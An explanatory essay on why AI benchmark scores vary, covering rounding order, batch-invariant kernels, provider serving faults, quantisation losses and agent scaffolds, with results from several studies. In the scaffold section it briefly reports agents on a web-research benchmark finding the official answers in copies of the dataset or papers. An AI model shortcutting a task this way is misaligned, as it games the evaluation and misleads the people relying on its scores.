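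The table gives the standard deviation of the accuracy score across the 12 configurations, in percentage points:

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
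| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

A standard deviation of 9 points reflects the small size of the test as much as the rounding. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, the result for that question has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at ¼ when p is one half. For 30 independent questions, the standard deviation of the score is therefore at most √(30 × ¼)/30, or 9.1 points. It reaches that limit only if the model has an even chance of getting each question right. If the model had an even chance on ten questions and always got the same result on the other 20, the standard deviation would be 5.3 points.

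The standard deviation of 9.15 points is probably a high estimate. Twelve runs give only a rough idea of a standard deviation, and the three runs on four L40S GPUs were unusually scattered, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. In the other three groups of three runs, it was between 3.3 and 5.8. About 5 points would fit those nine runs better and is also close to the result for the other reasoning model.

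MATH500 has 500 questions, so changes that raise and lower the score cancel out more. A spread of 4 or 5 points on 30 questions should shrink by a factor of about √(500/30), or 4, and it roughly did. The text of the answers was no more stable than on the smaller test. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, 99.6% of the MATH500 questions got more than one version of the answer across the 12 configurations, compared with 5.8% in FP32.

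The zeros for FP32 mean that the model gave practically the same answers across configurations. The score is therefore repeatable, but it may still be lucky or unlucky, because a slightly different prompt could have led the model to different answers and a score several points higher or lower.

### BF16 against FP16

Du and colleagues held the GPU fixed and changed only the number format. They compared BF16 with FP16 under greedy decoding on six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical texts, but switching formats changed between 49% and 100% of the outputs, depending on the model and the test. (Both formats have 16 bits, so this is a much milder change than deliberately compressing a model to 8 or 4 bits.)

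Switching between BF16 and FP16 changed whether Qwen2.5-3B was right on 19 of 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. It solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so its total scores were 27% and 28% respectively. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, the totals would typically have differed by about √19, or four answers, so the close match was partly luck. Llama-3.2-3B, which got 66% of the problems right with its usual chat format, changed on only 2%. A model that can only just solve some problems presumably has more answers that small rounding differences can change.

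On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, TinyLlama's pass-or-fail results were the same in both formats on every task, although only 32% of its texts matched. The agreement means little because TinyLlama solved only one task, so all but one of these matches were between two failing programs. Qwen2.5-3B is a better test because it solves about half the tasks. Its texts matched on 26.2% of the tasks and its pass-or-fail results on 97.6%, so for code, most changes in wording didn't affect whether the program worked.

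### Evidence from larger models

Yuan and colleagues ran no large-scale experiments on models above 70 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues tested none above 12 billion. Xin and colleagues provide the best evidence on somewhat larger models. They ran all 1,319 GSM8K test problems through a standard server at three levels of load: 8 requests at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once.

| Model | Problems with changed text | Problems with changed answer | Range of scores |
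|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.71–94.01% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.62–94.92% |

For both models, the highest and lowest scores were only four problems apart. But GSM8K is easy for models of this size and doesn't require very long answers. A hard test that requires tens of thousands of tokens per question would give near-ties more chances to affect the score.

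Agent benchmarks involve much longer runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two scaffolds and ten runs of each setup. Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), single-run scores still had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. Devstral 2, the largest model at 123 billion parameters, averaged 63.8% with one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Scores were no steadier under greedy decoding than at the models' usual temperatures.

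Rounding isn't the only possible cause of that spread, because the commands an agent runs can also behave differently each time. Devstral 2 also ran on its developer's own service, where the researchers couldn't control the software. The figures are better read as an upper limit on rounding's contribution.

None of these studies measures the effect of kernels alone on the accuracy of a model with more than 70 billion parameters. The Feynman experiment used a much bigger model, but it counted how many different texts the model produced and didn't grade them. The cause is the same at any size, because large models also choose between nearly tied tokens, but it is still unknown how often those choices change a grade on hard reasoning tests.

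### Spread and bias

A change in setup can increase the spread of a score, shift its average (bias), or both. Spread is how far results scatter around their average when someone changes the setup or reruns the test. If a kernel change turns nine right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, an evaluator should trust a single run less, but has no reason to expect the new kernel to score higher on the next test.

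Differences in rounding order seem to make scores vary with little or no bias. The nine-to-ten split in Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K answers fits this. On HumanEval, all four tasks that changed for the same model favoured FP16, but four changes would all go the same way one time in eight by chance. In a larger comparison, Xin and colleagues tested their own kernels against those in a popular server's deterministic mode. The differences in GSM8K accuracy ranged from −0.15 to +0.53 points. None was statistically significant, and the 95% intervals all lay between about −0.9 and +1.0. A small bias is possible, but a bias of several points is very unlikely, at least on GSM8K.

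One would expect this, because an engineer who changes the order of a sum can't know which near-ties will go in favour of the right answer. The same expectation wouldn't hold for numbers coarse enough to damage the model's reasoning.

Premise 3 is true of tuned kernels in a limited sense, since they can change an accuracy score even when they work correctly. But premise 4 is wrong about how scores depend on kernels. A 10% faster gemm reliably raises a LINPACK score, while a gemm that adds in a different order might raise a model's score by one question on this year's AIME and lower it by two on next year's.

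### Choosing the best run

If someone runs a test several times and reports only the best result, the spread between runs biases the reported score upward. For scores that follow a normal distribution, the best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true average. The best of five is 1.16 above, and the best of ten is 1.54. With a standard deviation of 1.6 points, those differences are 0.9, 1.9 and 2.5 points.

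In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the model Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% over ten runs with one scaffold and greedy decoding, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Its best run scored 25.2%. A developer who published only that run would overstate the model's average score by 2.9 points, close to the 2.8 predicted by the formula. On a test as small as AIME'24, a standard deviation of 5 points would make the best of 12 configurations look about 8 points better than the average.

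This can happen without anyone intending it. A team might check its setup and rerun the test after a disappointing score, but accept a good one without checking. It might also try several kernels or GPU counts and keep whichever scored best. Such a gain would disappear on new questions, much as SPEC's benchmark specials don't speed up other programs. Teams rarely report how many attempts preceded a published score.

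Readers make a similar selection when they look at the top of a leaderboard. The highest of many noisy scores tends to belong to a model that was lucky as well as good, an effect called the "winner's curse". In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that this effect overstated the scores of the two models tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified, at 79.2%, by about 0.9 points. The luck in their calculation comes from which tasks are in the benchmark, so it would remain even if every run were perfectly repeatable.

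If all developers reported the best of five runs, models whose scores vary by similar amounts between runs would have similarly inflated scores, and the ranking would change little. The bias favours developers who make more runs than the others.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to run the test many times and report the average with an error bar. Yuan and colleagues recommend this, with random sampling, when enough computing power is available. The standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. In their tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 in BF16, averages of 16 runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations, compared with 0.4 points for averages of 64 runs. At 64 runs, FP32 was no steadier than BF16 for that model.

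Sixty-four runs of a 30-question test need 1,920 answers, which is practical for a small model. Agent benchmarks are harder to repeat that often. If single runs of two agents each have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, an evaluator needs about ten runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. On SWE-bench Verified, those 20 runs require 10,000 attempts at fixing a bug.

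Computing in FP32 removes most of the rounding differences but takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers they checked differed between configurations.

Du and colleagues tried a method that needs even less computation, repeating only the last matrix multiplication in FP32, and only when the top two raw scores are within 0.001 of each other. This added less than 4% to the running time and raised the share of TinyLlama's GSM8K texts that matched between BF16 and FP16 from 41% to 63%. It stopped helping when the server handled eight or more requests at once.

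Batch-invariant kernels are slower because the software can no longer switch to whichever kernel is fastest for the current load. Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than cuBLAS. Generating 1,000 short texts with an 8-billion-parameter model took 42 seconds with batch-invariant kernels, down from 55 in a first version, compared with 26 seconds without them. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* reports that the serving program vLLM produced 55% as many tokens per second in batch-invariant mode as in its default mode.

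Xin and colleagues measured even larger slowdowns for the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang, which took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers with growing queues. Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels but tunes the choice among them for the expected traffic, then fixes that choice in advance. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for DeepSeek's V4 models, with the company's own gemm library in place of cuBLAS, and calls the overhead minimal.

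DeepSeek had reasons besides benchmarks for doing this. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another uses them to update the weights, and training can fail if the two round differently. In Xin and colleagues' test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a standard training run collapsed and the model's AIME'24 score fell from 29.2% to 8.5%, while a run with matching kernels stayed stable. The kernels changed the model in this test, but only the measurement in all the other experiments.

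Even batch-invariant results match only within one setup. Detent guarantees identical numbers for the same model on the same type and number of GPUs, with the same software version and settings. Two companies that serve the same model on different chips will still get different texts, so finding out whether the companies' scores really differ will require running the test more than once.

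## Serving faults and reduced precision

Adding numbers in a different order raises a model's score about as often as it lowers it. Other problems in the inference stack mostly lower it. These include kernel and compiler bugs, quantisation (storing the model in fewer bits to save memory), and wrong settings, such as an output limit that cuts off long answers or an outdated prompt template. Wrong settings have little to do with tuned arithmetic, but they caused most of the largest losses that researchers have traced.

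### The same model from different providers

Epoch AI tested how much the choice of provider affects a model's score on GPQA-Diamond. It ran GPT-OSS 120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2 through various providers, kept everything else the same, and averaged the scores from four runs of the 198 questions.

Every model's score depended on which provider served it. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI's chart shows GLM-4.6, then a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scoring about 80% through Together and Fireworks but less than 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since a single run at 80% has a standard error of only 2.8 points.

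Epoch AI found these problems:

| Problem | What happened | Could kernels be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | The provider refused requests because too many arrived | No |
| Empty or cut-off answers | The text stopped before reaching the token limit | Unknown |
| Output limit below the advertised one | The provider cut off long answers | No |
| Lost reasoning setting | Amazon Bedrock never received the reasoning effort that the evaluator chose | No |
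| Timeouts | A few answers took more than ten minutes | Only through speed |
| Endless repetition | The model repeated itself until it hit the token limit | Possibly, but rare |

Requests that kept failing counted as wrong answers. Epoch AI lists both Mancer and AtlasCloud for empty or cut-off answers, and Mancer for rate limits as well. If a provider returned nothing usable for half of the questions and answered the rest as well as the best providers, it would score 40%. So the lowest GLM-4.6 scores may barely measure how well the model reasoned on those servers.

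A serving fault can drop a model's reasoning setting without producing an error message. This happened when Epoch AI tested GPT-OSS 120B through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. On Bedrock, one of those providers, the model got the same score at all three levels of reasoning effort.

Epoch AI says that the way a provider divides a model among several GPUs has a measurable but small impact. This is the closest thing to a kernel effect in its account.

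Providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Epoch AI says this fits a wider pattern, in which new models arrive with bugs that engineers fix over time. Unfortunately, evaluators most want to test a model when it has just come out.

### MiniMax's 23 points

Epoch AI also mentions that the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference in its M2 model's tau-bench score between MiniMax's own interface and Chat Completions, the standard interface that OpenAI introduced. In tau-bench, an agent deals with simulated customers and uses tools to look up and change their records.

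The cause was that M2's earlier reasoning was missing from its input. M2 alternates between reasoning and calling tools, but MiniMax (2025) explains that Chat Completions has no way to send earlier reasoning back to the model with the next request. If an agent had worked out why a customer didn't qualify for a refund, the next request would include its tool calls but not that conclusion. M2 scored 87 on Tau², the newer version of the benchmark, with its earlier reasoning and 64 without it.

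The loss varied a lot between tests. On BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, the score fell from 44.0 to 31.4, but on SWE-bench Verified only from 69.4 to 67.2. MiniMax has an interest in promoting its own interface, but its explanation is plausible and doesn't involve kernels. The weights were the same, and the model received different input.

### Providers of Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi K2, began testing other companies' versions of the model because it heard so many complaints about them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each provider 4,000 requests and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service, and whether each call has the required format. The first check produces an F1 score that penalises both missing and unnecessary calls. A call to a weather tool that leaves out the city would fail the format check.

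These are some of the results for the K2-0905 version in November 2025:

| Provider | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls | Calls in valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| Chutes | at least 80% | 1,271 | 96.7% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
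| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Repeated runs on Moonshot's service agreed only 84% of the time on average, because the model samples at random, so the company treats anything above 80% as normal. Nebius was far from normal, making about half as many tool calls as Moonshot. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a call in the right format can still be the wrong thing to do, but an agent whose calls fail can't get much done.

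vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* documents the history behind the vLLM row. An engineer at first got only 218 valid tool calls from K2, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The main reason was that vLLM dropped a template setting that adds a marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying to it. vLLM also turned empty messages into stray bits of code in the prompt and discarded some good calls because their labels weren't quite in the expected form. Template fixes raised the number of valid calls to 1,007 without any kernel changes.

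Most of the remaining gap came from the "Enforcer", a component of Moonshot's service that vLLM lacked. It prevents the model from writing a call to any tool that the request didn't offer. The Enforcer therefore raised the official result in the table to 100%, above what the weights produce alone. The providers with 72% to 76% were probably running K2 without anything similar.

Users also reported odd benchmark scores for a later version, K2 Thinking. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to wrong decoding settings. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model is reasoning.

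### Defaults in the serving program

Comparisons of commercial providers can't separate all these causes, because outsiders don't know what each company runs. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models themselves, in five serving programs and a reference program. They used the same GPU, number format and prompts throughout, with greedy decoding and one request at a time.

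The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek that scored 78.5% on GSM8K in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Two of Ollama's defaults caused the gap. Ollama added a beginning-of-text marker even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.3 points. It also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, and switching that off raised the score by 11.7 points.

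A repetition penalty reduces the raw scores of tokens the model has recently used. Suppose the correct next digit in a calculation is a 7, which the model has recently used. It has a raw score of 22, and the next-highest score is 21, for an unused digit. A penalty of 1.1 divides the 22 down to 20, so the model writes the wrong digit.

With the prompts and defaults aligned, Pape and colleagues still found score differences of up to a few points from kernels and other optimisations, but no single optimisation consistently helped or hurt. In one program, a kernel chose arbitrarily between tied tokens. Making it break ties the same way every time lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA-Diamond score by 3.5 points, or seven questions, but the drop seems to be due to chance rather than harm from the change.

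Readers of a published score often can't check for such problems. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers that used locally run models and released no code. Only 36% of those papers named the serving program.

### Anthropic's three faults

In the best-known case of faulty low-level code, some users noticed in August and early September 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three overlapping bugs.

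The first bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another bug corrupted the choice of tokens, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The remaining bug affected top-k, the step that narrows the vocabulary to the few most probable candidates before the software chooses a token. Anthropic used a fast approximate version of this step on Google's TPU chips, and a compiler fault made it return wrong candidates at some batch sizes. In the earlier multiple-choice example, where "B" had a probability of 68% and "C" had 25%, such a fault could drop "B" from the list and leave the model to answer "C", even though every matrix multiplication was correct. Anthropic switched to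 an exact top-k and accepted a small loss of speed.

This is the closest case here to what the LINPACK comparison suggests, because engineers had optimised a routine for particular hardware and the optimisation changed the model's answers, although it made them worse.

Nobody has published how many points the faults took off benchmark scores. Sam McAllister (2025) reports that Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline. That could mean the average loss was small, or that the evaluations rarely triggered the faults.

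### How quantisation works

Suppose four of a model's weights are 0.82, −0.31, 0.07 and −1.40, and we want to store them as 4-bit integers from −7 to 7. A step of 0.2 lets the range just reach −1.40. Dividing each weight by 0.2 and rounding gives 4, −2, 0 and −7, which stand for 0.8, −0.4, 0 and −1.4 when the model runs. With 8 bits, the integers go up to 127, the step shrinks to about 0.011, and the weights become 0.816, −0.309, 0.066 and −1.400.

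The largest weight determines the step between representable values, so a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for all the other weights. Many formats therefore give each small block of weights its own scale. The 4-bit format MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 numbers, and NVIDIA has a rival format, NVFP4. AWQ and GPTQ convert a model to 4-bit integers while trying to protect the weights that matter most.

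Providers quantise models to save memory and time. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects published measurements for models of 9 to 20 billion parameters. Four-bit weights reduced a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 28 gigabytes to 10 and made it 2.1 times as fast for a single user. But with 256 requests at once, a 12-billion-parameter model ran only 2% faster, because arithmetic then takes most of the time and this kind of quantisation leaves the arithmetic in 16 bits.

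### What fewer bits cost

Eight-bit formats change benchmark scores very little. In Kadvani and colleagues' survey, every 8-bit version scored within 0.8 points of the 16-bit original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions. Of ten 8-bit results on GSM8K, four were higher than the original's and six were lower, with an average change of −0.2 points.

*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) examined a 4-billion-parameter model's individual answers to 3,380 questions from five tests. Converting the weights to FP8 changed whether the model was right on 3.4% of questions, twice the 1.7% that changed when Rane sent the same questions in a different order. The overall score fell by only 0.3 points. Storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens in FP8 had a similar effect, turning 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong compared with one 16-bit run.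 At 8 bits, then, quantisation behaves much like a somewhat larger rounding difference.

Four bits are more costly. All six 4-bit results on the full MMLU in Kadvani and colleagues' survey were below the original, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Losses on tests that require reasoning can be larger:

| Model | 4-bit format or method | Test | 16-bit score | 4-bit score | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
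| Qwen3-14B | AWQ | GSM8K | 88.4% | 84.2% | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NVFP4 | GSM8K | 85.8% | 82.0% | −3.8 |
| R1-Qwen-14B (further trained) | MXFP4 | AIME 2022–2025 | 64.8% | 56.8% | −8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | AWQ | OJBench | 11.3% | 9.3% | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | AWQ | OJBench | 13.9% | 10.7% | −3.2 |
| Devstral Small (24B) | AWQ | OJBench | 4.6% | 6.1% | +1.5 |

The first row is from Kadvani and colleagues' survey and the second from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which used 200 questions and five runs. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found a slightly larger loss for a Llama model in NVFP4. The model's GSM8K score fell from 85.1% to 84.7% in FP8, and to 79.8% or lower in NVFP4 with every conversion method tested.

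The AIME result, from *ReQAT* (2026), is the largest loss in the table. A long solution gives a slightly damaged model more chances to make a mistake, which is presumably why Moonshot uses AIME problems to catch bad quantisation at other providers. But the loss can be avoided. When *ReQAT* simulated the 4-bit rounding during the extra training, the 4-bit model reached 68.0%, higher than the 16-bit model with the same amount of extra training. OpenAI trained its GPT-OSS models with 4-bit weights from the start of post-training, so a provider that serves them in that format isn't degrading them.

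*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) reports OJBench results for coding agents that can run and revise their programs. Each agent attempted 115 competition problems three times. None of the drops in score was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but six of the eight 4-bit versions tested scored lower than the original. Some agents also worked differently at reduced precision. When a 7-billion-parameter model went from 16 bits to 4, the number of problems it solved without running its code fell from 17 to zero, while its solutions that involved running code rose from 10 to 25.

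Other evidence on agents is mixed. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on tool use in Polish and found no clear loss down to 3 bits, but a collapse at 2 bits. Letting that model retry a malformed step raised its success rate from 45% to 57%, a larger effect than any choice between 3 and 8 bits.

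The test's settings can also affect a score more than the number of bits does. Kadvani and colleagues found two published GSM8K scores for the same 16-bit Qwen3-14B, 67.6% and 88.4%, from evaluators who had set up the test differently. That gap is about five times the largest loss from quantisation in their survey.

### Why scores mostly fall

An empty answer is always wrong, so a provider that drops answers can lower a score but never raise it. Output limits that cut answers off can also only lower a score, as can the tight memory limits that crashed agents' containers in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment. Coarse rounding can turn a wrong answer into a right one by luck. But training adjusted the weights to make good answers likely, so disturbing them at random will usually make good answers less likely.

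A serving program can at best run the model as its developer trained it. That is a ceiling, rather like Rpeak for a LINPACK score, and better software brings the result closer to it. So when GLM-4.6 scores 80% with one provider and less than 40% with another, the higher figure is the better estimate of what the model can do. Premise 3 is right that accuracy scores depend on the inference stack, but most of the large effects here lower scores, whereas people who distrust AI scores usually suspect that tuning has inflated them.

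A model's unaided performance isn't a strict limit on its score, since tools like Moonshot's Enforcer can raise the result above it. A fault that lowers one model's score also makes its rivals look better. If an evaluator tests an open model through a careless provider and a closed model through its developer's own service, the comparison unfairly favors the closed model.

Evaluators can introduce an upward bias too. Epoch AI says that people who run benchmarks have to experiment with providers and try to reproduce known scores. This is a sensible way to find faults, but if the developer's score came from a lucky run, an evaluator who keeps switching providers until the scores match will tend to report a score that is also too high.

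### When customers get a worse version

A published score can describe a model fairly and still overstate what customers get, because the developer may test a well-run version and sell a worse one.

Claude Code had similar problems in spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In March, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made it seem frozen. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, much like the problem MiniMax described. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which it later found had lowered performance on one of its evaluations by 3%. The API, through which outside programs use Claude, was not affected, so an evaluator using it would not have detected the decline in Claude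 Code. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by April 20.

Those cases were mistakes and a misjudged default. A developer could also lower quality deliberately, for example by publishing scores for a 16-bit model and serving customers a 4-bit one. None of the cases here shows a developer doing that, and Anthropic's 2025 report says the company never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

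Outsiders would find it hard to detect reduced precision. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that compared outputs from five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B with those of a trusted copy on 2,000 prompts. Some companies' outputs differed much more than others', but the method couldn't distinguish heavy quantisation from a harmless difference in the prompt template. Outsiders don't have a trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only repeat a benchmark through the product customers use and see whether the score has fallen.

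## Scaffolds and the question of what is being tested

A scaffold determines what text the model receives and what happens to the text it writes. It can raise or lower a score by dozens of points even when the model runs correctly, whereas serving faults and quantisation mostly lower scores.

### How a scaffold handles one bug

Suppose a date library reads "30 February" as 1 March, and a benchmark task is to make it report an error instead. The benchmark supplies the project's files, a bug report and hidden tests that grade the result. The scaffold handles everything between the bug report and the tests.

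The scaffold starts by sending the model a prompt with the bug report and some instructions. In one scaffold, the only instruction might be to fix the bug. In another, the prompt might list the project's files and include an instruction to reproduce the bug before changing any code.

The prompt also describes the tools the model can call. With only a command line, a model may print a whole 3,000-line file to find the function that reads dates. A search tool that returns the 20 lines around each match would find it using far fewer tokens. The model only writes the request, and the scaffold runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation.

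A model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the conversation history at every turn. If each turn adds 4,000 tokens and the model accepts at most 200,000, the history stops fitting after 50 turns. The scaffold can then drop the oldest messages, which might include the discovery that a second function also accepts impossible dates. Or it can have the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction.

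When the model writes a malformed tool call, a strict scaffold ends the attempt, while a forgiving one returns the error message and lets the model try again. Some scaffolds run the whole task several times and submit one of the results. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. But the scaffold reaches that success rate only if it can pick out a correct fix without seeing the hidden tests.

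The scaffold also determines when an attempt ends. It may stop as soon as the model marks the bug as fixed, or at a limit on turns or money. A hasty fix might reject 30 February but also 29 February in leap years. A scaffold that runs the project's own tests before accepting the fix would probably expose the mistake, and the model could then correct it.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined agents' logs on three benchmarks and found that agents that verified their answers were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Some of that difference may be because the answers to easy tasks are also easier to check.

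### Why a scaffold is unlike a kernel

A gemm kernel multiplies two matrices, and their product has one correct value. A trained model is also a fixed calculation, which produces raw scores M(x) from a text x. The kernels compute M(x), and two correct kernels give the same result apart from rounding.

The scaffold supplies x. After each turn, it builds the next x from the previous x, the model's reply, and any tool output. There is no correct value for x, so two scaffolds can both work as intended and still give the same model different problems.

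LINPACK has no equivalent to a scaffold that tells a model to reproduce a bug first. TOP500's rules set the method for solving the equations, and the vendor's gemm, its tuned matrix multiplication routine, never changes the equations. The scaffold's instruction is more like a hint about how to solve them.

Premise 3 is therefore clearly true of scaffolds, but premise 4 is wrong because the dependence differs in kind from LINPACK's. A faster gemm completes the same elimination sooner, while a better scaffold changes the work the agent does.

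A scaffold doesn't always improve the work an agent does. The instructions for AssistantBench, a test of web research, are to return a blank answer if the agent can't find the information. Kapoor and colleagues found that their scaffold included a conflicting instruction to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models then wrote an explanation of why they were abstaining, which the grader treated as a wrong answer.

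A tool can also let an agent avoid the task. On the same benchmark, the researchers found eight cases where an agent with web access came across the official answer in a copy of the dataset or in a research paper. A matrix multiplication kernel could not have caused either of these results.

### Scaffold effects on coding and web tasks

On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bugs, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone makes up to an 11% difference for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It doesn't say whether these are percentage points, but they could be relative, since it uses "percentage point" for MiniMax's 23-point gap in the same post. If the models scored around 65%, relative differences of 11% and 15% would be about 7 and 10 points.

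On either reading, the scaffold matters more than prompt wording does on a plain question-and-answer test. Epoch AI considers it the most influential choice in setting up a benchmark that uses one, and says it matters most for weaker models. This may be because a strong model can work around a poor tool, for instance by writing its own search command.

Kapoor and colleagues tried to make such comparisons systematically. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a scaffold built for that kind of task with a general one that used the same tools and prompts everywhere:

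| Benchmark | Task | Runs in which the specialised scaffold won |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduce the results of a research paper | 9 of 12 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix real software bugs | 11 of 12 |

If the scaffolds were equally good and the runs independent, a specialised scaffold would win nine or more of 12 comparisons about 7% of the time, and 11 or more about 0.3% of the time. The runs aren't fully independent, because some use the same model at different reasoning efforts, but the advantage on bug fixing is still hard to explain by luck. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so some of the specialised scaffolds' advantage may have come from doing more work per task.

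Online Mind2Web tests agents on live websites. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, a scaffold that controls a browser through automation software, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would favour one company's models, even though every model had the same scaffold.

On that benchmark, GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracies were within two percentage points of each other. The two differ in model as well as scaffold, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

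A scaffold can score higher partly because it is faster. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, extra time closed the gap between two scaffolds' scores.

Kapoor and colleagues had little earlier work to compare their results with. Only two of the nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of the models they tested with the same scaffold.

### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The largest published scaffold effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games made by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours at each turn and chooses from at most seven types of action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the other 110 private and uses half of those, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models.

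The score depends on both how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it uses. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the agent used, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the agent took 20, the level scores 25%. (A cap limits the credit for beating the human, and later levels count for more.) Halving the number of actions can therefore quadruple a level's score, so differences between setups may look larger here than they would on a pass-or-fail test.

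*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the foundation's November results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the standard setup uses the same minimal interface for every company's models, and a model can carry forward notes it writes in its visible replies. The adapted setup, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize says it doesn't give models extra tools, such as code execution, unless it declares them. Its description of the adapter doesn't mention hints about the games.

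More detail is available for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives semi-private scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
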